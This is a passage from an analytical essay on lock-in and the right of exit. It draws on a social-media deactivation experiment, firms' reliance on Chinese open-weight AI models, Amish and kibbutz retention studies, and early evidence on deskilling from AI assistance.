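Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment on TikTok and Instagram measured a trap of this kind. In the summer of 2023, the researchers told students that a computer would draw a payment at random, and that they could take part in the four-week deactivation only if the payment was at least as much as they had asked for. Students had no reason to exaggerate, because asking for more could lose them the offer but could not raise the payment. The researchers would check profiles and screenshots to confirm that students had stopped using the platform.

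The researchers also asked users about a case between leaving alone and everyone leaving: how much money they would need to stop if all the other participating students at their university were also being offered money to stop. On the question about everyone leaving, students could ask for a payment or offer one. The researchers promised to pay everyone else whatever they required, so students didn't need to feel guilty about choosing to shut the platform down. The large-scale version would go ahead only if two-thirds of a university's students signed up.

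| Average for current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed when others are also being paid to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The 2023 draft put the first and third TikTok figures slightly higher, at $59 and $28. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) restates the findings and adds people who didn't use the platforms. Among TikTok's non-users, 83% would also have paid something to be rid of it.

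The fact that students are free to quit TikTok but don't is weak evidence that it makes them better off. If we set a student's well-being at zero when the platform doesn't exist on campus, using it alongside everyone else is worth −$24, because the average user would pay $24 to be rid of it for everyone. Quitting alone is $55 worse, or −$79. A user who can choose only between these two will keep the app, and an economist who looks only at that choice will record a benefit of $55. No single student could choose the option worth zero. When the researchers asked people who wanted the platform gone why they still used it, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

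The second row of the table shows why this trap is worse than the one on the bus route. Once fifty riders return to the bus, each is content to keep riding. But TikTok users still wanted $39 to stop when their fellow students were being paid to stop too. This suggests that many of them would return after a collective exit. Bursztyn and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by breaking an agreement that everyone wants kept. In such a case a sign-up sheet isn't enough, and people need some way to bind themselves to the agreement. Some of the $39 may reflect friends outside college who would still be on TikTok, though, since students estimated that only 60% of their mutual friends on Instagram were also in college.

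The sample probably underrepresents people who like the apps most, since only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who started the survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Even so, 39% of those who refused in the Instagram survey said they would prefer a world without it. Participants put the chance that the large-scale Instagram study would happen at about 45%, and those who thought it likelier valued the platform's existence even less, so doubt probably made the result look weaker than it was. The Instagram result is still much weaker than the TikTok one, since $6 is close to nothing and fewer than half of users would have paid. On TikTok, 60% of users would pay for a four-week shutdown, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without the app, which may be because a month's break that everyone takes together is more attractive than losing the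 app permanently.

A firm can also raise its sales by making it more unpleasant to go without its product, even if the product gets no better. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles and so marks out people who don't own an iPhone.

### How tightly do AI suppliers hold their customers?

Several things can tie a user to one AI model. An assistant may have stored months of information about the user's work and preferences. A firm may have tuned its prompts to one model's quirks, connected the model to its own files and software, and trained its staff around it. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, worry most about the stored information. They argue that users will be stuck with one assistant unless they can take their personal context to another, and that regulators could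 require suppliers to allow this. They compare this context to the following people spend years building on a social network. That comparison probably overstates the problem, because a description of someone's preferences can be copied, unlike their followers. People can also use two assistants at once, and an assistant doesn't become much more useful to someone when their friends use it too.

Better evidence about firms comes from an investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China into Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, adapt and run on their own computers. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported the warning that if such models take root, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In their foreword, the two Republican chairmen use those magnitudes to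 describe earlier Chinese technology. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace Huawei and ZTE network equipment. The chairmen say only that replacing adapted AI models "can take months of work", though they add that models are far harder to find than equipment, because firms can rename them and build them into other products. The forecast of several years therefore rests mainly on an analogy with earlier technology and on the fear that nobody will know where the models are.

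The companies' statements to investigators suggest shorter switching times. DoorDash, the food delivery firm, had 25 families of Chinese models in real use. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the company estimated that one model, embedded in a larger system, could take six months to replace, and that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. DoorDash had an obvious reason to tell a hostile committee that it wasn't dependent, and estimates like this one tend to be optimistic. But even if replacing that model took three times as long as estimated, that would be a year and a half for the hardest case at one company.

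Cursor, a coding tool, is more deeply committed because its maker, Anysphere, built its main model by further training a Chinese one. Switching to a different base model would presumably mean repeating much of that training. Anysphere plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, but has made no decision and set no timetable (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*).

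The chairmen also expect the pattern Klemperer described, in which low initial prices give way to high ones. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and researchers at a Chinese state academy have written of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Open weights limit how far this can go. Airbnb and DoorDash have paid the developers nothing, and a firm can keep running a copy it has downloaded even if the terms for newer versions change. A customer who rents a closed model over the internet has no such protection, because the supplier can raise the price or withdraw the model.

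On this evidence, lock-in to one AI supplier is real but moderate, and nobody has shown that it is third-degree. The firms picked models that were cheap and worked well. If those models endanger national security, the harm falls largely on people other than the buyers. That is a good reason for a government to act, but it would be just as good without lock-in.

### A supplier is easier to leave than AI

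Airbnb shows how different the two kinds of dependence are. One of its Chinese models powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts. Moving that work to an American model would be a software project. Having employees do it instead would take almost 1,700 people working eight-hour shifts every day, assuming ten minutes per conversation. The chairmen's remedy is for American developers to build an alternative. Even if that succeeded completely, these firms would rely on AI as much as before.

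In *Position*, Kim, Lee and colleagues use "AI Lock-In" for this broader condition, in which people and institutions lose the ability to function without AI, whoever supplies it. They count lost skill among the causes. If so, lost skill is a switching cost that grows over time. They argue from scenarios and do not measure how far the process has gone. Hila similarly extends Arthur's model, in which markets get stuck on inferior products, to delegation lock-in, in which people get stuck in inferior habits.

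Easier switching between suppliers could strengthen this wider dependence. A firm that can replace a failed model within a day has less reason to keep staff who can do the work without one. Letting them go may be a good decision, since most failures affect one supplier at a time, but it leaves the firm exposed to anything that affects all suppliers at once.

The sceptics' best argument is also weaker for AI. Markets often escape from inferior products because the owner of a better one can profit by paying the first customers to switch. Nobody owns the practice of working without AI, just as no company could sell the students a campus without TikTok. Some businesses do have a stake in unaided work, such as a publisher that advertises human translators, and they may preserve some of it. But they can charge extra for it only while their customers believe it was done without AI.

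## How many people leave communities that they are free to leave?

A few communities have kept an older way of life for generations while the society around them gave it up, even though any adult in them is legally free to leave. The best documented are the Amish, a Christian group whose members speak a German dialect and travel by horse and buggy. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish live in North America, 32% more than in 2017. That growth comes from large families and a high retention rate (the share of people raised in a community who stay as adults), and almost none of it comes from outsiders joining.

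### How Amish membership works

Amish children are not yet members of the church. They can choose to join in their late teens or early twenties through baptism, when they kneel before the congregation and promise to keep its Ordnung, an unwritten code of conduct. Rumspringa, the period before baptism when parents relax their supervision, usually starts at sixteen. *Leaving the Amish* (McConnell, 2020) notes scholars' objection that plenty of young people do nothing wild during rumspringa, though television has made it famous as a non-stop party.

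For most Amish, leaving has much harsher consequences after baptism than before it, and they know this before they are baptized. People who leave after baptism face excommunication and shunning, which means, for example, that they may not eat at the same table as church members. Those who leave without being baptized have broken no promise, and the church does not shun them, although relations with their families often cool at first. Only the strictest groups judge them about as harshly as people who leave after baptism.

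### Fewer departures in each generation

Amish settlements publish directories that list each household and usually note what became of its grown children, so researchers can count departures without surveying anyone. *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish* (Greksa and Korbin, 2002) used the 1993 directory of the Geauga settlement in northeast Ohio, which covered 3,768 adult children from 674 families. Of these, 83.3% were Amish and still lived in the settlement, 8.5% were Amish and lived elsewhere, and 8.3% were no longer Amish. The share who had left differed greatly between older and younger people. The table combines the figures for men and women.

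| Year of birth | Adult children | No longer Amish |
|---|---|---|
| 1928–37 | 181 | 31% |
| 1938–47 | 467 | 17% |
| 1948–57 | 785 | 11% |
| 1958–67 | 1,036 | 5% |

Meanwhile, the share of Geauga household heads who farmed fell from 31% in the 1973 directory to 17% in the 1993 directory, and the share working in factories, lumber yards and construction rose from 48% to 60%. Departures fell as contact with outsiders increased, though many observers had expected such contact to draw young people away. Families whose father worked in a factory or lumber yard were no more likely than farming families to have had a child leave the community (13% against 15%).

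The directory doesn't show whether people left before or after baptism, so we can't tell how many faced shunning. For 29% of the people whom Greksa and Korbin counted as non-Amish, the parents had given no information, and some of these people may have been living in another Amish settlement. If all of them were, the overall share who left would be about 6% instead of 8%. A couple who left with their children would presumably not appear in the directory at all. The youngest group, aged 25 to 35, also had less time to leave, though most people who leave do so as young adults. These problems make the exact figures uncertain, but they are too small to explain a fall from 31% to 5%.

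Other settlements followed a similar course. Greksa and Korbin cite the sociologist Thomas Meyers, who found that the departure rate in the Elkhart-LaGrange settlement in Indiana fell from about 18% to 5% between 1920 and 1969. The highest rate they cite, 51%, comes from a small Illinois settlement during a factional quarrel and is based on only 36 families. High retention among the Amish therefore seems fairly recent, and their rules do not seem to have always guaranteed it.

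The most complete recent count is by the demographers Cory Anderson and Stephanie Thiehoff, who combined 71 directories covering about 263,000 people, or roughly 90% of the Amish population at the time. Anderson told Penn State that about 85% of people born Amish remain, and that even fewer seem to have left in recent years. Elizabethtown College also gives 85% or more, but it defines retention as the share of Amish children who join the church as young adults, so someone who joins at 20 and leaves at 30 counts as retained. The overcount is probably small, since Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth* mentions only "a few members" who leave after baptism.

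### Strict groups keep more of their children

Departure rates differ greatly between Amish groups, which range from the very strict to the New Order, whose churches allow more technology. McConnell reproduces departure rates for three groups in Holmes County, Ohio, from the 2013 book *The Amish* by Donald Kraybill, Karen Johnson-Weiner and Steven Nolt. The birth rates beside them come from *The Varying Fertilities of the Amish Groups of Holmes County, Ohio*, which counted live births among women aged 45 and over.

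| Group, from strict to lenient | Share who leave | Births per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Andy Weaver | 2.6% | 7.79 |
| Old Order | 25.1% | 6.09 |
| New Order | 40.4% | 5.76 |

The ranking is more reliable than the size of the gaps. L. Friedrich's earlier analysis of a Holmes County directory, from 2001, ranked the groups in the same order but found that people from New Order families were four times as likely to have left as people from Old Order families, compared with 1.6 times in the table.

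In Associated Press' *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups*, Kraybill explained the pattern by how much each group's life differs from life outside it. He said that strict groups tend to live in secluded places and under rules that make the outside world seem intimidating. Lenient families already live much like members of related churches that allow cars, so their children have less to change if they leave. Leaving is therefore a bigger change in some groups than in others. A New Order woman who joins one of those churches may change less about her daily life than an Andy Weaver woman who joins the New Order, yet only the New Order woman counts as having left the Amish.

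### Almost nobody joins

Anderson and Thiehoff also tried to find everyone who had grown up outside the Amish and joined as an adult. They looked for surnames that aren't Amish and asked two well-informed converts to fill in the gaps. They found 154 people: 22 married couples, 64 single men and 46 single women. The website Amish America, in *Study: Only 154 People Have Joined the Amish in Nearly a Century*, quotes their finding that many of these converts later left. The oldest convert they found was born in 1934, so the count covers roughly the last 70 or 80 years. It excludes converts in Latin America and people who came from closely related churches, though the researchers expected that including the second group would at most roughly double the count.

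Greksa and Korbin counted 311 people in the directory for Geauga, a single settlement in Ohio, as no longer Amish. That is about twice as many people as had joined the Amish in all of North America.

The Amish let outsiders join but don't look for converts, and a newcomer has to learn a language and many customs that Amish children absorb without effort. People who leave have things to learn too. The former Amish in Sullivan's study, *A Recipe for Success in the 'English World'* (2018), had trouble finding jobs and apartments and getting a driver's licence. But millions of people around them already live the way they are trying to live, and can show them how.

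Other demanding religions take in converts easily. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints baptised a record 385,490 converts worldwide in 2025, according to Religion News Service's *How the LDS church is growing and shrinking* (2026). The church sends out missionaries, and its converts can keep their cars, jobs and usually their language. A whole way of life seems harder to enter than a strict faith.

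A century ago the Amish lived much as their rural neighbours did, The Washington Times (2012) reported. The neighbours then bought cars and connected their houses to the grid, one household at a time, while the Amish did neither. The neighbours' descendants could in principle join the Amish, but almost none do. The comparison is imperfect, because joining the Amish also means accepting their religion, and someone who only wants to live without electricity can do that alone. Even so, a minority can keep an old practice alive for its own children without giving everyone else a usable way back to it. People who go on working without AI might likewise preserve their skills but be of little help to anyone who wanted to return to working that way.

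Amish churches may be able to attract more converts, though, by making themselves easier to join. Anderson and Thiehoff saw a sign of this in the 24 converts, out of 154, who belonged to a small network of churches in Maine that hold services in English. But some of the 24 might have joined another Amish church if the Maine ones had not existed, so the network may have added fewer than 24 converts to the total.

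### Retention in other groups

Comparable figures for other groups come mostly from surveys that ask adults what religion they grew up in and what religion, if any, they have now. *Latter-day Saint Trends in the United States* draws on several such surveys, and *Grieving the Living*, an article on former Jehovah's Witnesses, cites another from 2014.

| Raised as | Share who stay | What counts as staying |
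|---|---|---|
| Amish | About 85% | Joining the church as a young adult |
| Not religious | 74% | Still having no religion as an adult |
| Latter-day Saint | 49% | Still identifying as a Latter-day Saint |
| Jehovah's Witness | 34% | Still identifying as a Jehovah's Witness |

The rates depend heavily on how staying is defined. If it also required attending services at least once a month, the Latter-day Saint rate would be 42%. American Jews have one of the highest rates of continued identification, but only 18% of those raised Jewish still identify as Jewish and attend monthly. The Amish standard is among the most demanding, because baptized members have to live by the rules every day. The Amish lead is therefore probably larger than the table suggests. On the other hand, the surveys include people in their sixties and seventies, who have had decades to change their minds. When researchers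 followed Latter-day Saint teenagers for only eight years, until they were 20 to 22, about 76% still identified with the church.

Retention can also fall quickly. *Latter-day Saint Trends in the United States* puts the rate at 82% in the 1980s and 46% since 2010, based on a survey that included relatively few Latter-day Saints. Someone who saw only the 1980s figure could easily have underestimated how many people would later leave.

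### Why do so many Amish stay?

Two communities could each have 100 young adults, of whom 85 stay. In one, people would lose nothing by leaving, and the 85 stay because they like the life. In the other, 40 would stay anyway, and the remaining 45 stay only because they would lose their families if they left. The retention rate is 85% in both. It measures how many people stayed given what they would have lost by leaving, so we need other evidence to tell the two communities apart. A retention rate would also count as retained the TikTok users who would have paid to be rid of the app.

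Changes in the departure rate over time are more informative than its level. McConnell reports that Kraybill, Johnson-Weiner and Nolt link rising Amish retention to the growth of Amish schools, the end of the military draft, and the success of Amish small businesses, which let young people earn a decent income without working a farmer's hours. The draft applied only to men, but in Geauga departures among women fell just as steeply, from 30% to 5%. The end of the draft therefore can't have been the main cause there, unless most of the women who left in earlier years were following men. Better work is a more plausible cause, and it would mean that people stayed because staying had become more attractive.

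Leaving may also have become harder. Joseph Donnermeyer, a rural sociologist, told The Washington Times that the gap between Amish and ordinary American life is wider than it used to be. Greksa and Korbin also noticed the gap widening but saw it more favourably. They thought it may have strengthened young people's sense of being Amish, and that those who work among outsiders can now compare the two lives. On balance, the Geauga figures suggest that departures didn't fall mainly because leaving became harder, since wages and outside acquaintances should make leaving easier and both were increasing at the time. The difficulty of leaving could still explain much of the overall departure rate, since a man who knows how to leave may stay because he can't bear to lose his brothers.

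The difference between strict and lenient groups fits either account. The distance Kraybill describes makes leaving harder. But the economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in 1994 that strict churches are strong because their demands keep half-hearted people away, and those who remain get more out of belonging.

Selection over generations could raise retention even if no family changed. Strict groups have more children and keep more of them, so they make up a growing share of the Amish. Suppose that an Andy Weaver group and a New Order group start with 1,000 adults each, that everyone marries within their group, and that the rates in the Holmes County table stay constant. Across both groups, 81% of the first generation of children would stay, then 88% of the second and 92% of the third. This effect is slower than the change in Geauga, where departures fell from 31% to 5% in about one generation.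 In the example, they fall from 19% to 12% in one generation.

Upbringing clearly matters, but its effect is hard to isolate. Only 22% of the Geauga families had a child who left. At least one younger sibling also left in 60% of families where the first-born had left, compared with 15% where the first-born had stayed. Some parents may have been worse at passing on Amish values. Or an older brother who had left may have offered a place to sleep and shown that leaving was possible, in which case the pattern reflects how hard it is to leave rather than upbringing. Kraybill thought that upbringing steers young people so strongly towards baptism that their choice is partly an illusion, but that the illusion helps the church because people who believe they chose the rules are more willing to obey them.

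Shunning is probably not the main reason the Amish stay, though it gets most of the public attention. Jehovah's Witnesses also shun members who leave after baptism, yet two-thirds of the people raised as Witnesses no longer identify with the group. People raised without religion mostly remain without it, although nobody punishes them for converting. Witnesses mostly don't face the other difficulties the Amish face in leaving. They speak the same language as their neighbours and work in the same places, so someone who leaves already knows how to live outside the group.

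The Amish are also one of the strict communities that survived. The Reformed Mennonites, from the same Anabaptist tradition and known for shunning even close relatives, had about 2,000 members in 1900 and 350 in 2019. Small, strict communities that failed to keep their children have mostly become too small to notice, so the Amish retention rate is probably close to the highest that such rules can produce.

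## When is a right to leave a real option?

The share of people who stay in a community doesn't show how many of them could have left. Political philosophers discuss this problem when they write about the right of exit, because liberal states have to decide how far to tolerate groups that restrict their members.

### Is freedom to leave enough?

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas pictures a free society as an archipelago of communities that tolerate one another. A community may live by rules that outsiders find oppressive, as long as it lets its members leave. He describes the right of exit as "nothing more or less than the right to repudiate authority" (quoted in Fagan 2006, *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'*). Kukathas considers it the only fundamental right an individual has, and thinks it is enough to make membership legitimate. He doesn't ask whether members have thought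 hard about their lives, since he believes whim and accident explain much of what anybody does. He also denies that having a lot to lose makes people less free to leave, though it may change what they decide.

This is a low standard, but there is a serious argument for it. Everyone's upbringing makes some ways of life hard to imagine, so a government that could intervene whenever it judged that people weren't really able to leave could intervene almost anywhere. Governments have used such powers badly. Canada and Australia, for example, took many Indigenous children from their families in the name of giving them better lives.

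The philosopher Susan Moller Okin replied in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that girls and women often have the most reason to leave their group and are the least able to. Groups that treat women badly often give girls less schooling, marry them young and bring them up to see no other role for themselves. A girl who marries at 16 and has two children by 19 may have a much stronger reason to leave than her brother, but much less chance of managing it. Fagan similarly distinguishes having a right of exit from being able to exercise it, and argues that for some women the option does not effectively exist. The option value argument for preventing human extinction has the same weakness, since there too the people who most need a way out may be unable to use it.

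Kukathas could still be right about when governments should interfere, since a government may have good reason to leave a group alone even if many of its members are trapped. But Okin is right on the separate question of whether staying is evidence that a way of life suits people.

### Who bears the cost of an exit?

In *Culture and Equality* (2001), the political philosopher Brian Barry divided the costs of leaving a group into three kinds. Intrinsic costs are part of leaving itself, as when a Catholic who leaves the Church can no longer take communion. Associative costs come from other people using their own freedom, as when old friends stop calling. External costs are losses that a group has no right to impose, as when it gets someone sacked from an ordinary job for changing religion. Barry thought a liberal state should prevent or make up for external costs, but it can't order anyone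 to stay friends with a former member.

The boundaries can be hard to draw. Refusing to eat with a former member is an associative cost, but refusing to buy from his workshop may ruin him if all his customers belong to the group. Property raises a similar problem. The Hutterites, religious relatives of the Amish, own everything in common. In 1970 Canada's Supreme Court ruled that men expelled from a Hutterite colony could not claim a share of its assets, although they had worked there for years.

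Leaving also affects people who stay. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation in decline by leaving or by complaining and pressing for change, which he called voice. Easy exit can weaken voice, because those who care most about quality tend to leave first. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad even though lorries were taking its customers. The customers most likely to complain had left, and the railway could count on public money to cover its losses.

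Complaints carry more weight when the person complaining could leave. Albert Hirschman found that leaving and speaking out reinforced each other in East Germany in 1989, when the sight of people fleeing to the West helped bring others out to protest. A community serves dissatisfied members best when they can leave but have some reason to try to change it first.

### Does rumspringa give Amish teenagers a choice?

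The political scientist Steven Mazie used rumspringa as a test case in *Consenting Adults?* (2005), asking what Amish teenagers would need in order to consent freely to membership. Rumspringa is a well-timed exit option, since leaving before baptism has much milder consequences. But a 17-year-old who goes to parties at weekends and sleeps at her parents' house learns more about how outsiders enjoy themselves than about how they earn a living. She has also trained for Amish life but not for life outside it.

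Her training is limited partly because of *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until age 16. Three fathers, two of them Amish and one from a closely related church, refused to send their children beyond the eighth grade, and a court fined each of them $5. The US Supreme Court sided with the fathers on grounds of religious freedom. It reasoned that another year or two of school would add little to what the children learned by working, and it saw no evidence that people who left the Amish became a burden on society.

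Justice William Douglas dissented in part because the Court had mostly considered the parents' wishes and not the children's. He wrote that a child might want to be "a pianist or an astronaut or an oceanographer" and would have to break with the Amish to do it. Only one of the three children had testified about her own views.

The Court was right that many people can earn a living with eight years of school. Choy (2016), in *Religion and the Family*, matched a directory of the Holmes County settlement in Ohio with 1988 property tax records and found that the median Amish household owned buildings worth $60,729, almost exactly the median value of a home in Ohio. But earning a living is a lower standard than having a choice of careers. Amish boys learn trades that outsiders will pay for, while girls mainly learn to run a household. Boys in the settlement were more likely to leave, which fits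 Okin's argument, though girls may also have liked Amish life better.

A limit on schooling is probably not enough to hold a community together. Every Amish group ends school at about the same age, yet the strict and lenient groups in Holmes County keep very different shares of their children. Wang (2020), in *Religious prohibition and sacrifice*, used the *Yoder* decision to study the limit's effects and concluded that it helped the Amish keep out people with little religious commitment and grow through larger families. If so, the limit raises retention partly by changing who belongs, as well as by making it harder for members to leave.

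### How parents' money can keep children Amish

In Choy's model, Amish limits on schooling and technology lower what people earn if they stay. Someone who can earn less from an extra hour of work will spend more time on other things, including looking after ageing parents, which is what the parents want. This differs from the more obvious explanation, that the limits are meant to make children less employable elsewhere.

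Amish children who can earn more outside the community have a reason to leave. Parents could threaten to disinherit them, but loving parents rarely carry out such threats. The church makes the threat believable by pressuring parents to follow through. It punishes departure instead of neglect because it can see whether a son is still Amish, but not how well he looks after his mother. It also shuns those who leave, a penalty that no single family could impose.

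Suppose staying Amish costs a son $200,000 in lifetime earnings. If he cares only about money, his father can keep him Amish by making a $300,000 inheritance depend on it, but a $100,000 inheritance would be too small. But if the son would pay $120,000 to avoid being shunned, the $100,000 inheritance is enough, because leaving would cost him the equivalent of $220,000.

The model implies that children of richer parents should be less likely to leave the church. Choy followed children aged 8 to 16 in 1988 until 2010 and found outcomes for 93% of them. About 15% had left the church. Children whose parents' buildings were worth twice as much were about 5 percentage points less likely to have left. Parents' wealth made no clear difference to whether children moved away, which the church doesn't forbid.

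These results fit the model but don't establish it. Choy had no wills to examine, and a rich father can also make staying more attractive without any threat, by giving his son a farm or a workshop. The evidence that the community strengthens parents' resolve is mostly anecdotal. One man who had left a strict group said his brothers would shun someone in front of the whole family but not in private.

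### What happened when the kibbutzim lost their money

The kibbutzim, Israeli communities founded on socialist principles, provide better evidence about the cost of leaving, because a financial crisis changed that cost. For most of the twentieth century, members of a kibbutz shared all income equally and owned no private property, not even their homes. They could leave at any time, but they received only a modest payment instead of their share of the common wealth.

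*The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky, 2007) treats income sharing as insurance. Young people agree to share their earnings before they know how much they will be able to earn. Those who turn out to be high earners could later do better alone, but common property keeps them from leaving because they would lose it.

Suppose that half the members could earn 100 outside and the other half could earn 60. Sharing their earnings gives everyone 80. If common property provides another 20 per member, everyone gets 100 and nobody gains by leaving. If the property provides only 10, everyone gets 90 and the high earners will go. In general, equal sharing survives if the property is worth at least half the difference between high and low earnings:

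K ≥ (θ_H − θ_L) / 2

K is the common wealth per member, and θ_H and θ_L are what high and low earners could make outside.

In the 1980s many kibbutzim borrowed heavily to enlarge homes and expand factories. High inflation made the loans easy to repay until 1985, when the government's plan to end inflation raised real interest rates sharply. Each kibbutz's losses depended largely on luck, such as when it had borrowed. Kibbutzim had covered one another's debts until new rules ended that, and each then had to live on its remaining wealth.

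Abramitzky collected data on 184 kibbutzim, about 70% of the total. While all of them still shared equally, those with more wealth after the crisis lost fewer members. Each step up on a four-point credit rating was associated with an exit rate 0.57 percentage points lower, after allowing for differences such as size and average age. Support for socialist parties made no clear difference to exit. He had no exit figures from before the 1980s, so the study doesn't directly show that departures rose most where wealth fell most. Departures could also have damaged a kibbutz's credit rating. But kibbutzim had similar living standards before the crisis, and the losses were partly accidental, so wealth probably affected exit.

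*Testing Self-Selection in Migration* (Abramitzky, 2008) followed a sample of 1,577 kibbutz members between the censuses of 1983 and 1995 and found that 343 had moved out. Having at least a high-school education raised the chance of leaving by almost 10 percentage points, and people in highly skilled jobs were also more likely to go. Educated people leave the countryside in most places, but the pattern was stronger in kibbutzim than in other rural areas. Overall, people were less likely to leave kibbutzim than those areas, which suggests that the property rule held some people back.

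From the late 1990s most kibbutzim gave up equal sharing. *The Effect of Labor Market Liberalization on Political Behavior* (Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues, 2022) reports that a change needed at least 75% of the votes at a general meeting, and that members of a reformed kibbutz kept their own earnings, minus a tax that supported older members and those on very low pay. By 2004 only about 15% of kibbutzim still shared everything equally, and richer kibbutzim were more likely to.

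The example helps explain why low earners voted for unequal pay. If all the high earners leave, the others have the property to themselves and get 60 + 20 = 80 each. If the kibbutz pays the high earners 100 to stay, it can still pay everyone else 80. So once the high earners are ready to go, the low earners lose nothing by agreeing. Older members may also have voted for reform because they feared that their children would otherwise leave. Hirschman thought exit could strengthen voice in this way, since young people's ability to leave gave them influence over the rules.

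The reform also changed what members wanted. In surveys covering 240 kibbutzim between 1993 and 2011, Abramitzky and colleagues found that the reform increased support for unequal wages and for a safety net, and reduced support for owning factories and farms in common. Living standards had improved, so members may have learned that the new system worked better. But a return to equal sharing would presumably need a large majority too, and fewer people now want it.

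### Four conditions for a real exit

These cases suggest that a right to leave is a real option only if people know what the alternative is like, have the skills to live that way, can afford to leave, and have somewhere to go.

| Condition | Amish 18-year-old before baptism | Kibbutz member around 1990 | Office worker who wants to stop using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows outsiders' leisure better than their work | Good, since most had served in the army with outsiders | Good for those who did the job before AI |
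| Skills | A trade for most boys, less for girls | Good for the educated | Depends on recent practice |
| Affordable cost | Strained family ties and perhaps an inheritance | A share of the common property | Slower work and perhaps the job |
| Somewhere to go | Ordinary American society or a Mennonite church | Any Israeli town | Employers who still accept unaided work |

Failing any one of these conditions can keep someone in. In the AI tool example, the option to go back was worth 0.4 × r × (12 − c), where c is the cost of returning and r is the chance of being able and willing to return. Suppose c is 5, everyone who regrets adopting the tool wants to go back, and each of the other three conditions holds for four people in five. If the failures are independent, r is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and the option is worth 1.4, compared with 4.8 for free and certain reversal. If the same fifth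 of people fail all three conditions, r is 0.8 and the option is worth 2.2 on average. The higher average obscures Okin's problem, because that fifth has no way out.

An office worker who learned her job before AI knows what working without it is like, but a colleague who has always used it doesn't. A week without AI won't teach him much, because he will be slow for most of it. Whether either of them still has the skill to work without AI depends on how quickly unused skills fade.

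How much someone loses by giving up AI depends heavily on other people. Suppose a freelance analyst writes ten reports a week with AI and six without it, and clients pay by the report. Giving up AI costs her 40% of her income, which she might accept. But if her main client sees what others produce and starts to require at least eight reports a week, she loses the contract. In Barry's terms, the slower work is an intrinsic cost. The client's new minimum is harder to classify, because the client is free to require more reports and nobody is punishing the analyst for giving up AI.

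A student who gives up AI has less income to lose and more to gain, since the purpose of the work is practice. An essay written alone may get a lower mark than a classmate's AI-assisted one, but the student who wrote it may do better in a supervised exam. If a course is graded entirely on work done at home, the student still risks the lower marks and gets little credit for the practice. Having somewhere to go could then mean being able to switch to a course with more exams, as long as some university still offers one.

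Hirschman's warning applies here too, because the teachers and employees who dislike AI most may be the first to retire or move to a workplace that uses less of it. Leaving solves their own problem, but it also leaves fewer people at their old workplace to ask whether it is using AI well.

### Leaving something that nearly everyone uses

Giving up AI is in some ways easier than leaving the Amish. Nobody has to make a vow or lose their family over it, and people can give up some uses while keeping others. A lawyer can draft her own arguments and still let software search old cases. For now, many workplaces use little AI, so a person who wants to avoid it can often find one to work in.

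The comparison fails if nearly everyone comes to rely on AI. Someone who leaves the Amish joins an existing society, whose employers, landlords and schools already expect people to live the way she wants to. Around Holmes County, that society includes Mennonites who share much of her faith but allow cars. Someone who gives up a nearly universal technology has no such society to join. Her bank, her doctor and the firms she applies to will still use AI, so she is more like an outsider trying to live like the Amish without an Amish community.

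In his 1992 essay *Are There Any Cultural Rights?*, Kukathas accepted that freedom to leave a community means little unless there is a wider society open to people who want to leave. In most disputes about exit that society already exists, so philosophers can concentrate on whether people can reach it. The condition is a problem for his own argument when the wider society has itself adopted the technology someone wants to leave behind. There may then be no society without it to join, and one person can't create one, whatever their knowledge, skill or savings.

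## Does relying on AI weaken the ability to work without it?

Suppose an office worker who has drafted reports with AI for two years loses access to it and writes a bad report alone. She may just need time to readjust to working without it. She may have lost the skill, which is called deskilling. If she has had AI since her first day in the job, she may never have acquired the skill, which some medical educators call never-skilling. Or she may still be able to write a good report but no longer be willing to spend a whole day on one.

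The way back is different in each case, and so is the evidence that would reveal it.

| What has happened | What would show it | What going back takes |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary drop | People do worse just after losing AI, then recover within days | A little patience |
| Deskilling | Experienced people do worse than they did before AI, even after settling back in | Practice |
| Never-skilling | Learners who had AI know less than similar learners who didn't | Full training, and someone to give it |
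| Lost willingness | People abandon tasks they are able to do | A reason to persist |

Many experiments test people within an hour of taking AI away, when these effects are hard to tell apart.

### Ten minutes with an assistant

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised trials with American adults recruited online. Two trials used fraction problems and one used reading comprehension. Half the participants had a chatbot next to the problems. It had been given each answer, so they could type "answer?" and copy the result. After five to twelve problems, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

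| Trial | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass that check by copying from the chatbot. The check removed 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it. In the second trial, the researchers screened everyone before the chatbot appeared, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping in that trial was small enough to be due to chance.

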